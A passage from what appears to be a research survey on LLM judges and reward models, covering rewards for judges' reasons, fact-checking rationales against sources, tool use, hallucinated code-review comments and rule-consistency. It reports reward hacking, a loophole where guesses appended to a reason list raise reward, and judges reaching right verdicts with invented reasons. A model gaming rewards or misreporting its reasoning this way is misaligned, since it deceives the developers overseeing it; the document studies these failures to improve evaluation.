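In the advertisement example with a 100-character limit, the experts made four points. The losing set left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, while the winning set left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 recovered three of the four points, and the smaller o3-mini recovered none.

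Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models and found that this was typical of the pair. The two were about equally accurate in their verdicts, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash differed in a similar way. Even the best models scored only around 0.4 for rationale consistency. The researchers call a right verdict for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that elsewhere means a model hiding its goals. Their experiments give no evidence that the judges intended to deceive.

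The measure seems stable. Replacing the model that does the matching with a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed the scores. The models also ranked in much the same order on 207 creative-writing comparisons by other annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

A low score, however, shows only that a judge left out experts' reasons, and the reasons it gave may still be true. When o3-mini scored zero, its reasons included the true observations that the winning set had a heading about the limit and labelled each of its options. A judge can also score 100% while giving false reasons, if it recovers all three of an expert's points and fills its two remaining places with inventions. The measure therefore can't show how many of a judge's reasons are false, and a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of them are.

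### A reward for the experts' reasons

For training, Wang, Liu and colleagues turned the matching into a reward that also depends on the order of the judge's reasons. At each reason that matches a human point, they take the share of matching reasons in the list so far. They add up these shares and divide by the number of human points, which gives a quantity called average precision. The final reward is

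R_final = average precision × R_outcome

where R_outcome is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. Both factors are necessary. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own rationale.

How much an invented reason lowers the reward depends on its place in the list. Suppose an expert made two points and the judge gives three reasons, two that match and one that is invented. If the invented reason comes first, the average precision is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. If it comes second, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If it comes last, the average precision is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the same as without it. An invented reason lowers the reward only if a matching reason comes after it. Adding another guess to the end of the list can therefore raise the reward but cannot lower it. The researchers did not limit the length of the list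 during training.

They compared this reward with the usual reward for verdicts, keeping everything else the same:

| Training | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The gain was much smaller on creative writing, probably because the training data came from HelpSteer3. The fall in the second row may matter more than the rise in the third, because it is good evidence that outcome-only training can make a judge's reasons worse. Both judges earned almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, so a developer who watched only the verdicts would not have noticed that the reasons had got worse.

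The worse reasons did not necessarily contain more hallucinations. DeepSeek-R1 sorted the judges' reasons by seven kinds of flaw, none of which is a false statement about the answers. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training and fell to 0.05% when the reasons also earned reward. Claims that could not be checked against the answers followed the same pattern. Verdict-only training had mostly made the judge vague, and a vague judge may even hallucinate less, because a reason like "Response B is more detailed" says little that could be false. With the combined reward, 98.7% of reasons cited specific evidence. Such reasons are more useful and easier to check, but they also contain more details that could be wrong.

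The judges trained on both signals also gave better verdicts. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle differences without being swayed by style, and JudgeBench contains harder questions of knowledge and reasoning:

| Judge | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
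| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Wang, Liu and colleagues used the larger judges to train a policy and tested it on Arena Hard v2, a set of demanding user requests. With the judge trained on both signals, the policy scored 69.1% on creative writing, against 62.0% with the verdict-only judge. On the other hard prompts, it scored 21.2% against 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that creative prompts improved more because they often contain hidden constraints, such as required elements or strict word limits, which a careless judge does not check.

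### Human critiques as a training signal

The work by Wang, Wang and colleagues appeared a month earlier, in January 2026, and also uses HelpSteer3. Before settling on a reward, they tested several ways to tell whether a judge's critique is correct, using 49 critiques they had labelled themselves. One was to ask a language model directly, much as meta-verification does. Another was to have the model extract the main arguments from the judge's critique and from a human's, and measure the overlap.

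| Model doing the assessment | Asked directly | Compared with the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

There are only forty-nine cases, but the gaps are large. They are a problem for DeepSeek's approach, because models seem to be less reliable on the question that bears most directly on hallucination. The comparison is not quite fair to DeepSeek, though. Shao and colleagues trained their meta-verifier on mathematicians' grades and used it on proofs, while the models here had no such training and assessed critiques of everyday answers.

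Wang, Wang and colleagues used the overlap between the judge's arguments and the human's in their reward. They measured it with an F1 score, which combines the share of the human's arguments that the judge found with the share of the judge's arguments that the human also made. Using only the first share had led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. A correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus λ if the overlap is above 0.5. A wrong verdict earns 0 whatever its reasons, because the critiques behind wrong verdicts were almost always flawed too.

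Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, published in October, kept the idea of a bonus but went back to single points. They trained a model to write, for each pair of answers, a list of key points that a good critique should cover. A second model labels each point as a match if the critique covers it correctly, missing if the critique leaves it out or covers it incompletely, and incorrect if the critique misstates it. With m matches, u missing points and e incorrect ones, the quality of the critique is

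q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

and a right verdict earns 1 + λq. This formula treats a misstatement as worse than an omission, which rationale consistency does not. A critique that covers three of four points and leaves out the last scores 6/7, or 0.86. If it misstates the last point instead, it scores 6/8, or 0.75.

It still covers only misstatements about points on the list. In the refund example, the only point on the list might be that the answer correctly applies the rule on opened software. If a judge covers this point but also invents a merit, saying that the answer "also explains the 30-day window", q remains 1 because no key point concerns the window.

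The four rewards differ in what the reasons must agree with and in how much a lucky verdict is worth:

| Method | What the reasons must agree with | Right verdict, no acceptable reason | Right verdict, ideal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | The proof | 0 | 1 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | An expert's list of points | 0 | 1 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | An expert's critique | 1 | 1 + λ |
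| Li and colleagues | A generated list of points | 1 | 1 + λ |

Multiplying the verdict score by the reason score penalizes invented reasons more than adding a bonus for good reasons does. With multiplication, a judge with no acceptable reason earns the same as one with the wrong verdict, whereas with a bonus it still earns a decent reward if its verdict is right. But the larger penalty is fair only if the expert's list of reasons is complete. Under Qwen's reward, a judge that reaches the right verdict for a true reason the expert did not mention also earns nothing.

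Li and colleagues also used cases where all of a judge's attempts reached the wrong verdict. Such cases normally teach the judge nothing, because training works by comparing attempts and every attempt earns 0. They picked one failed attempt and had the judge try again with the key points and their labels in the prompt, but without the right verdict, so that it could not simply switch sides. If the new attempt succeeded, it replaced the failed one.

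They trained a judge based on Google's Gemma3-12B with and without the bonus. Among its correct verdicts, the share with an unreliable critique, meaning one that did not agree sufficiently with the human's, was 25.8% without the bonus and 17.1% with it. This is a clear improvement, but the rate is still about one in six. They used GPT-5.5 to assess the critiques, so the assessor was at least a different model from the one that supplied the reward.

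They also reran the two earlier methods and found little or no improvement over the ordinary verdict-only reward. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the Gemma3-12B judge's verdicts were 67.4% accurate with the verdict-only reward, 66.6% with Qwen's rationale consistency, 67.2% with similarity to human critiques, and 70.3% with their own method. On a smaller Qwen model, the earlier methods again did about as well as verdict-only training. The rerun may understate the earlier methods, since researchers have little reason to tune a rival method as carefully as their own, and the rationale-consistency judge could train only on the 12,000 pairs that came with human critiques, while the others used all 60,000. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that the Qwen team's large gains are typical.

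Wang, Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 64.8% for their smaller judge, against 61.6% when they trained it without the reward for critiques. But the seven benchmark scores they list for the full method average only 63.4%, so the gain is closer to two points than three.

### Incomplete reasons

Experts leave out some true reasons. An expert who has noticed that an advertisement breaks the character limit may not bother to mention its weak opening. A reward based on that expert's list gives a judge no credit for pointing out the weak opening, just as if the judge had made the point up. If the judge mentions the opening before the limit, its reward falls. Such rewards teach a judge to say what experts tend to say. This should usually favor true reasons over false ones, because experts' reasons are mostly true, but it also discourages a judge from raising points the expert missed.

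Meta-verification does not have this problem, because it compares each reported fault with the proof and needs no list. But it depends entirely on the meta-verifier's judgment, and untrained models were not very good at that task in the test with 49 critiques. Neither side has settled the question with the most direct evidence, a human count of the false claims in judges' rationales before and after training.

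### The cost of experts' reasons

Expert reasons are also expensive, which Wang, Liu and colleagues name as the limitation of their method. Their partial answer is that developers who collect preferences often ask for written reasons anyway, because annotators choose more carefully when they must explain their choice, and that splitting the reasons into separate points adds little work. But they doubt that models could write the reasons in place of experts, because even the best models recover only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

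Others have tried to get more out of a small number of human critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model, called MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would have earned if compared with a human one. This let them use preference data that had no written reasons. Without MetaRM, rewarding critiques where human ones existed and verdicts elsewhere worked worse than rewarding only verdicts everywhere. They had to keep retraining MetaRM because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's style of critique changed. Their method made each training step take 17% to 26% longer. In *EnGRICH*, the model that writes the key points serves the same purpose. It learned from the 12,000 pairs with human critiques and supplied key points for another 48,000 without them. Both verdicts and critiques improved steadily as the number of human critiques increased from none to 12,000, and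 Li and colleagues already saw gains with 3,000.

Shao and colleagues went furthest by automating the labels that mathematicians had provided. For each new proof, their judge writes many independent analyses. When an analysis reports a fault, several meta-verifications vote on whether the fault is real. The proof receives the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided the votes uphold enough of the analyses with that score. If the votes uphold no reported fault, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The researchers say that spot checks agreed well with experts, though they give no figure. The procedure assumes that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, which is plausible because a report of a division by zero in step 4 directs the meta-verifier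 to that step.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model, a judge that marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, without human labels. A language model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its training label. A judge trained on these labels scored 67.5 on a benchmark for locating the earliest error in a solution, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks and 66.4 for one whose labels came from a model that had seen the correct final answer. Seeing the answer apparently made the labelling model too lenient towards bad steps in solutions that reached it, and too harsh on good steps in solutions that did not. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority labels matched theirs 89% of the time and single checks 76%.

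The vote covers only the labels. For the version of the judge that also writes reasons, the researchers randomly picked one check whose labels all matched the majority and used its explanations unchanged. A check with the right labels but an invented explanation could therefore enter the training data. They also tried having the model criticise and revise its own check, told to look for wrongly flagged steps and flawed reasoning. This does address the explanations, but on its own it worked less well than voting on each step.

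The judge that wrote reasons was slightly worse at locating errors, with a score of 65.7, but its verdicts were more useful for training. A policy trained on them averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 44.1% using the judge that gave only labels and 43.9% using a reward for matching the known answer. Written reasons can evidently help even if the judge was never rewarded for making them true.

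For mathematics, a formal tool can provide the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, to label every step of 10,634 proofs in ordinary prose. Judges trained on these labels then read prose proofs without Lean. Lean's labels don't share a language model's systematic errors, but they only mark steps as right or wrong and don't assess a judge's explanation of why. *LeanPRM* did not train a judge on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from Lean and how much from practice on proofs. Anthropic's Claude models made all the wrong steps, which may not cover the range of errors that a judge will meet.

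### Rewarding a critique for what it achieves

A critique can also be judged by its effect. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained a critic for creative writing and research reports, which have no proof or answer key to check. A writer model produces a draft, the critic comments on it, and the writer revises it.

The simplest reward, the quality of the revision, has much the same loophole as rewarding only the verdict. A capable writer may improve the draft while ignoring the critique, and an invented fault would then earn full credit. Kim and colleagues therefore gave a language model the request, draft, critique and revision, and had it judge whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it, and whether that aspect improved. The model also checks that the critique and revision stay faithful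 to the request, then gives a score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.

They had already found that impressive critiques are not always useful. A language model rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average the writer followed them hardly any better and its revisions gained little. Using a larger writer with the same critiques made much more difference. A critic with 8 billion parameters, trained on the new reward, helped the writer more than an untrained critic with 120 billion. It also did better than critics trained only on the quality of the critique or only on that of the revision. This supports rewarding reasons together with their results, but it is little evidence about whether the training stops critics from inventing weaknesses, because whether a weakness is real is only one part of a single overall score, and a language model judges it.

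### Meta-verification as training data

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) adopted much of DeepSeek's design for a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model that competed in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. They kept meta-verification but used it as training data. Of the 414,890 worked examples they used to train one version of the model, 52,016 showed how to assess the reliability of a judgment. The model learned this by imitation, along with writing, checking and repairing proofs.

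Moshkov and colleagues dropped the reward for honest self-assessment in the version they trained by reinforcement learning. They changed the weights in DeepSeek's formula from 0.76 for the proof's score and 0.24 for the self-assessment to 1 and 0. Both versions then served as judges in the competition system, and their critiques guided the repair of failed proofs. The system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the threshold for a gold medal. A judge can thus give useful critiques without a reward for its reasons during reinforcement learning, at least if it starts from a strong model and a proof must pass 16 separate judgments. Moshkov and colleagues do not compare this with a run that kept the self-assessment reward, so their result does not show whether the reward would have helped.

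## The case for giving judges sources and checking their claims against them

Rewarding a judge's reasons changes what it tends to write, but the judge still works from memory and its own reading of the prompt. Other researchers would give the judge relevant evidence, which they expect to make it invent less. They also expect a checker, a model or program that tests claims against a source, to catch much of what the judge still invents. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) compares reward models with the people who label training data, who can look things up or use a calculator when a question is hard, while an ordinary reward model has to rely on what it learned in training. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) adds that evidence from outside the model does not depend on the model's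 biases.

### How a factual consistency check works

A factual consistency check tests whether a source supports a given claim. For a judge's rationale, it works as follows:

1. Split the rationale into single claims. Replace words like "it" with whatever they refer to, so that each claim makes sense alone. Set aside matters of taste, such as a complaint about a curt tone, because no source could settle them.
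2. Find the passage that bears on each claim. If the source is one short page, the checker can read all of it. If the source is a long document or the web, the checker has to search.
3. Compare the claim with the passage and label it supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
4. Keep the supported claims and drop the others. If the verdict depended on a dropped claim, have the judge decide again from what remains, or abstain if that isn't enough to decide.

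In the refund example, the answer correctly tells a customer that he can't return a game he has opened. Suppose that a judge fails this answer and its rationale contains four claims:

| Claim in the rationale | Where the checker looks | What it finds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer refuses a refund because the software is open. | The answer | The same reason | Supported |
| The answer states a 14-day limit. | The answer | No time limit | Not mentioned |
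| The refund page allows refunds on opened games. | The refund page | No refunds on opened software | Contradicted |
| The law obliges shops to refund opened games. | The refund page | Nothing about the law | Not mentioned |

The last three claims were the judge's only grounds for failing the answer. Without them, the judge has an accurate description of the answer and a page that agrees with the answer, so it should change its verdict to a pass.

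The label "not mentioned" means different things for the 14-day limit and the legal claim. The answer is complete evidence of what it states, so if it contains no 14-day limit, the claim that it does is false. The refund page is not complete evidence of the law, so a checker that has only the page should treat the legal claim as unverified. A checker with access to statutes could go on to refute it.

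The checker also has to compare each claim with the right text. An earlier version of this judge praised the answer because it "also explains the 30-day window", but the answer does not explain it. If the checker receives the answer and the refund page as a single text, it may find the 30-day window on the page and label the judge's false claim as supported. The first step should therefore record which text each claim is about.

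Dropping a claim sometimes leaves a correct verdict with no reason to support it. For example, the judge passed the answer because "after ten days the refund period is over", but the page gives 30 days. Once that claim is dropped, the judge has to decide again, and it should reach the same verdict from the rule on opened software.

For the comparison in step 3, developers can use an entailment classifier, a model trained to estimate the probability that a passage implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither. These outcomes correspond to the three labels. Such classifiers are usually small and need little compute, and they don't write explanations, so they can't invent false ones. But they work best when a single passage is enough to judge the claim. To refute the claim that the refund period is over, a checker has to combine the 30 days on the page with the ten days in the customer's question.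 A language-model checker can read the question, the answer and the page together and explain its label, but it needs more compute, and its explanation can be false, just as any other judge's can.

When the source is the whole web, most of the work is in step 2. The checker in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) searches for evidence on each claim in up to five rounds, with five results per round. After each round, a language model decides whether the evidence is sufficient and rewrites the query if it isn't. The checker opens the most promising web pages and PDFs, splits their text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, about 1,500 words in all. If the checker still can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can search the web on its own.

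Full texts matter because search snippets can mislead. SAFE, an earlier checker that many others build on, reads only the snippets. Fan and colleagues point out that it can reject a true claim because the supporting sentence is further down the page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Checking by hand is slow. Two postgraduates needed around ten hours to extract and check about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions.

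### Checks on the answer and checks on the judge

A judge can also apply this procedure to the answer it is grading, by splitting the answer into claims, looking them up and basing its verdict on what it finds. This detects hallucinations by the graded model and should make the verdict more accurate, but it does not detect hallucinations by the judge. A judge could have correct search results for every fact in the refund answer and still wrongly write that the answer states a 14-day limit, an error that only a check on the rationale would expose.

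Most experiments that give judges sources or tools, including those by Li, Chai and colleagues and by Findeis and colleagues, use them to check the answer being graded. The experiments measure how often the judge picks the better answer, so they are direct evidence about its verdicts but only indirect evidence about whether it invents reasons.

### What sources and tools add to verdicts

The simplest source to give a judge is a reference answer, but the two results reported above seem to conflict. Seeing the correct answer made judges much more accurate in the experiments by Sun, Yu and colleagues, but in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* only the original material helped. The difference is probably due to the task. When a problem has one correct answer, the judge can simply check whether an answer matches it. A judge looking for unsupported statements can't rely on a good output on the same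 subject, because the original material may support statements which that output leaves out.

A reference answer has to exist before the judging starts, while a tool can fetch or compute evidence as the judge needs it. An early example is Themis, the reward model that Li, Chai and colleagues built in 2023 from Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Themis could use seven tools. For each answer, it wrote down whether it needed one, called it, read the result, wrote a rationale and then gave a score. The researchers trained it on 13,604 questions, each with a good and a bad answer, and tested it on another 1,469. It scored the good answer higher 93.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the same model without tools. The gain varied greatly from one tool to another:

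| Tool the questions called for | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Weather records | 83.5% | 100% |
| Calendar | 84.0% | 100% |
| Code interpreter | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Calculator | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Wiki knowledge base | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google search | 72.4% | 64.9% |

The average probably overstates what tools would add in everyday use, because the researchers built the test around the tools. Accuracy fell with Google search, but when they trained a version of Themis only on search questions, its accuracy rose from 65.1% without the tool to 76.1% with it. So search can help a judge, but the judge has to learn to use the results, and learning other tools at the same time seems to have interfered.

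Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, kept an ordinary scalar reward model and added separate checks to its score. Their system, RewardAgent, computes the reward for an answer y to a request x as

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

where r_RM is the scalar model's score, each aᵢ is the score from one check, and λ and wᵢ are weights, all of which they set to 1. A language model first decides which checks the request calls for. One check covers instructions with hard limits, such as a maximum length. It writes a short program for each limit and runs it on the answer, which would have caught the broken 100-character limit that o3-mini missed in the advertisement example. The other check covers facts. It lists the factual differences between two answers, writes queries about those differences, gathers evidence and scores each answer. Facts on which the answers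 agree can't decide between them, so skipping those facts saves time.

With GPT-4o mini running the checks, RewardAgent averaged 72.5% on three benchmarks, while the scalar model alone averaged 56.5%. Most of the gain on knowledge questions came from the factual check; without it, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 52.9%.

This result is not strong support for grounding, because by default GPT-4o mini wrote the evidence from memory. When Peng and colleagues let the system use Google instead, JudgeBench accuracy fell from 68.2% to 60.7% and the overall average from 72.5% to 70.3%. They suspect that the search results contained irrelevant material. Some of the change may be chance, because the switch also moved two of the instruction-following scores by about eleven points in opposite directions, and looking up facts should matter little on those tests. Still, nothing in these results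 suggests that an outside source helped GPT-4o mini. The gain seems to have come from making the model consider each factual difference separately.

Findeis and colleagues tested judges from OpenAI's GPT family with a web-based fact checker adapted from SAFE and two tools that run code, one for programs and one for mathematics. A language model decides whether a tool would help assess each answer. If so, the judge sees the tool's findings before choosing between the answers. Otherwise, the ordinary judge decides. For the factual test, the researchers generated pairs of long answers and inserted errors into one answer in each pair. For the programming test, they paired 310 correct solutions to competition problems with incorrect solutions by GPT-4.

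| Task | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |

The first two rows show that the tools' benefit depends on the prompt used as the baseline. The ArenaHard prompt gives the judge fuller instructions and has it write its own answer first. This prompt alone raised accuracy by fifteen points, and the tools then added only two. A developer who tested the tools only with the simple prompt would have credited web search with a gain that a better prompt could mostly have provided. The result fits the finding by Sun, Yu and colleagues that judges often fail to use what they know.

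No prompt came close to matching the tools on programming. The ordinary judges did worse than chance because they tended to prefer GPT-4's incorrect programs. This may be because judges favor text that resembles their own. Running the programs overcame this preference, which is the best support for the claim that outside evidence can correct a judge's bias as well as fill gaps in its knowledge.

The tools were less useful on other tasks. On arithmetic word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the ArenaHard judge did better without tools. On simple programming tasks, where the better judges were already more than 97% accurate, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 wrong decisions on tasks they had not designed the tools for. In nine, the system chose the wrong tool,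 for instance checking facts when the better answer was a refusal on safety grounds. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without the tool.

Across these studies, running code and looking up a date help judges more reliably than searching the web. This is probably because a failed test needs little interpretation, while search results have to be read and interpreted. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the language model alone decides what the search results establish.

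A judge may also make little use of the evidence it is given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much judges use the information in their prompts, and that most judging tasks use standards that a model would have learned in training anyway. A judge could do well on such a task without using the supplied standard. To test whether a judge uses its prompt, researchers have to supply evidence or instructions that differ from what it would otherwise assume.

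### HalluJudge and comments on code

Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluJudge*, checked critiques instead of answers. The software company Atlassian uses a language model to comment on proposed changes to its code. The source for each comment is the diff, a list of the lines that a change adds and removes. The researchers treat a comment C as a set of claims and define

G(c) = 1 if some part of the diff directly supports claim c, and 0 otherwise.

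A comment is hallucinated if G(c) = 0 for at least one of its claims, and a claim that is only partly right gets 0. In one example, a change made a program fetch a user's details in the background instead of waiting for them. The reviewing model warned of an SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, but the diff contained no database query. In another, the reviewing model recommended a method that works only on an optional value, a kind of container that may be empty. But the diff called a different method on the same value, which showed that it was plain text, not an optional value.

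Two researchers compared 143 comments with their diffs, and a third settled disagreements. They found that 32 comments (22%) were hallucinated. Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 wrote the comments, so the problem was not confined to weak models. The work on training judges' reasons did not count unsupported claims. This study nearly does, but it counts the comments that contain such claims rather than the claims themselves.

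The researchers then had Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 rate each comment from 0 (fully aligned with the diff) to 4 (completely misaligned), using four prompts. The direct prompt was just a request for a rating and an explanation. Another added five rated examples, and a third required the model to trace each claim to particular lines. The most elaborate, "tree of thoughts", required it to argue that the comment was grounded and then that it was not, match each claim to the diff, consider whether the comment went beyond the change, and then weigh the results.

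Gemini 3 did best with the tree-of-thoughts prompt, with an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the direct prompt and 0.79 for the other two prompts. GPT-5.1 scored between 0.67 and 0.76. The evidence that checking claim by claim helps is mixed, since the prompt that told the model to trace each claim did slightly worse than the one that didn't. A direct check with Gemini 3 cost about $0.009 per comment, which is cheap enough for routine use.

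These scores may overstate how well the checker detects hallucinations. If GPT-5.1's stated precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.64 covered only hallucinated comments, its score would be higher than the reported 0.67, so the figures may be averages over hallucinated and sound comments. If so, a recall of 0.85 is less impressive, because a checker that called every comment sound would reach 0.78.

The researchers also compared the ratings with the reactions of Atlassian's developers. Of the 557 comments with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 370 (about 66%) had a thumbs-up. Among comments that the checkers rated grounded, the share was between 67% and 72%. That is hardly better than the share among all the comments, though Tantithamthavorn and colleagues call it good alignment. The best checker by F1 score rated only 65% of the liked comments grounded, so using it as a filter would have removed more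 than a third of the comments that developers liked. Going by the published figures, developers seem to have liked about two-thirds of the comments it rated grounded and about two-thirds of the rest.

A thumbs-up does not prove that a comment was grounded, because developers may be polite or may like a useful suggestion despite a mistaken detail. The diff also contains little beyond the changed lines, so a true comment about a function elsewhere in the project can count as hallucinated. A checker with access to the whole project might agree with developers more often, but it would have to find the relevant code first.

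### Real sources that do not support the claim

A judge can also cite a real source for something it does not contain. The best figures on this come from *HalluHard*, although it tests models' answers to questions, not judges' rationales. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues tested the models on 500 of them, each with two follow-up questions, and told the models to cite sources for their factual claims. They counted reference failures, where the cited work does not exist or its details are wrong, separately from content failures, where the cited work does not support the claim. In one content failure, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, but described it as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

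They published separate rates for the research questions:

| Model | Web search | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search nearly eliminated made-up references, but the models still often cited real works that did not support their claims. With web search, this happened in at least 45% of GPT-5.2's claims and at least 22% of Claude Opus 4.5's, even assuming that every claim with a bad reference also had unsupported content. One likely reason, according to Fan and colleagues, is that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model that has seen only a title and a snippet can cite a paper correctly but has to guess what it says.

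Web search did not help in every subject. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 33.5% of its claims without search and 35.6% with it. That model is from late 2025, and newer ones may do better, especially if they can open the documents.

A judge that supports a criticism with a citation is doing much the same task, so it probably makes the same errors. A citation in a rationale is therefore weak evidence that the criticism is sound. To test the criticism, a checker must open the source and compare it with the claim. Searching the source for the quotation is not enough, because a genuine quotation may be irrelevant to the claim. The comparison is harder for checkers than confirming that a work exists. The *HalluHard* checker agreed with human annotators on 97% of references but only 88% of content.

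### One rule or the whole rulebook

Giving a judge more of the source can also make it less likely to report a violation. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The model replies that it is generally considered safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. They add in a summary for Princeton University that the reply doesn't encourage the user to contact a medical professional. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it judged the reply against a rule on regulated advice, but wrote "I don't see major violations" when it was given a rulebook containing that rule.

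If the reply does break the rule, the judge's failure to notice is an omission, but its statement that nothing is seriously wrong is false, much like an invented merit.

The researchers tested six judges on 500 exchanges between users and models, with a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A judge could answer that an exchange broke a rule (1), that it did not (0), or that it was unsure (½). If breaking any rule counts as breaking the rulebook, the verdict on the whole rulebook should equal the highest verdict on any single rule:

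Y_C(s) = max Y_cᵢ(s)

When a judge checks an exchange against a whole rulebook, its verdict should match the one that follows from its answers on each rule. For example, if it says no to two rules and is unsure about a third, it should be unsure about the three together. The researchers called a judge inconsistent on an exchange when the two verdicts differed. The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges with two rules, and on 40% to 80% with all 57.

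The judges were almost always more lenient when they saw the whole rulebook. Many of the largest changes were on style rules, such as the rule to be concise, but the judges also became more lenient about trying to prevent imminent harm in the real world and staying within an agreed scope of action. The presence of the other rules made the judges apply individual rules more leniently. They were not failing to add up the results, because when a judge had to give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always followed from the individual ones.

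Going through the rules one by one in a single response made three of the six judges more consistent and two less so. Training worked better. The researchers rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the whole rulebook agreed with its separate verdicts, which reduced its inconsistency on new exchanges from 71% to 38%. They also had a model rewrite the rules to remove ambiguity. The two best rewrites stated which rules take priority and added exemptions. These rewrites made the judge consistent on 18% and 21% of exchanges where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on 4% where it had been consistent.

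These figures measure disagreement and do not show which verdict was right. Checking each rule separately also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time for each rule, and these errors are independent. It would then report at least one false violation in about 4% of cases with two rules and 68% with 57. Real errors are probably not independent, but some of the rise in inconsistency may still come from false alarms in the separate checks rather than leniency towards the rulebook. However, Liao and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which judges assessed rubric compliance better when they considered each item in a separate call.

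If separate calls are better, each call should give the judge one rule, along with any rules about priority and any others that the rule refers to. For this rulebook, that means 57 calls for every answer. A search for the relevant rules would reduce the number of calls, but if the search misses the rule on regulated advice, the judge will never apply it to the reply about melatonin.

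## The case for restricting what a judge can write

Rewarding a judge for giving good reasons makes false claims less likely, and a checker finds them only after the judge has written them. A stricter approach is to prevent the judge from writing some false claims at all. A judge that can output only PASS or FAIL can't add a made-up 14-day limit to its verdict, and one that can fill its quotation field only with text copied from the refund page can't attribute an invented sentence to that page. In *RULERS*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) want judging to be less like creative writing and more like extracting evidence into a fixed form.

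Restricting what a judge can write guarantees that every judgment follows the rule, while training and checking only make that more likely. But a program has to enforce the rule as the judge writes, so the rule can cover only what a program can test at that moment, such as whether a word is on a list or a phrase is on a page. A program can rarely test whether a claim is true.

### How constrained decoding works

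Constrained decoding changes the probabilities from which a language model draws each token. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a common method, in which a parser checks the text so far against formal rules and returns the tokens that may come next. The decoder then sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking) and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 (renormalisation). In 2023 developers could do this only with models whose probabilities they could see, which excluded OpenAI's commercial service. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built structured output into their services.

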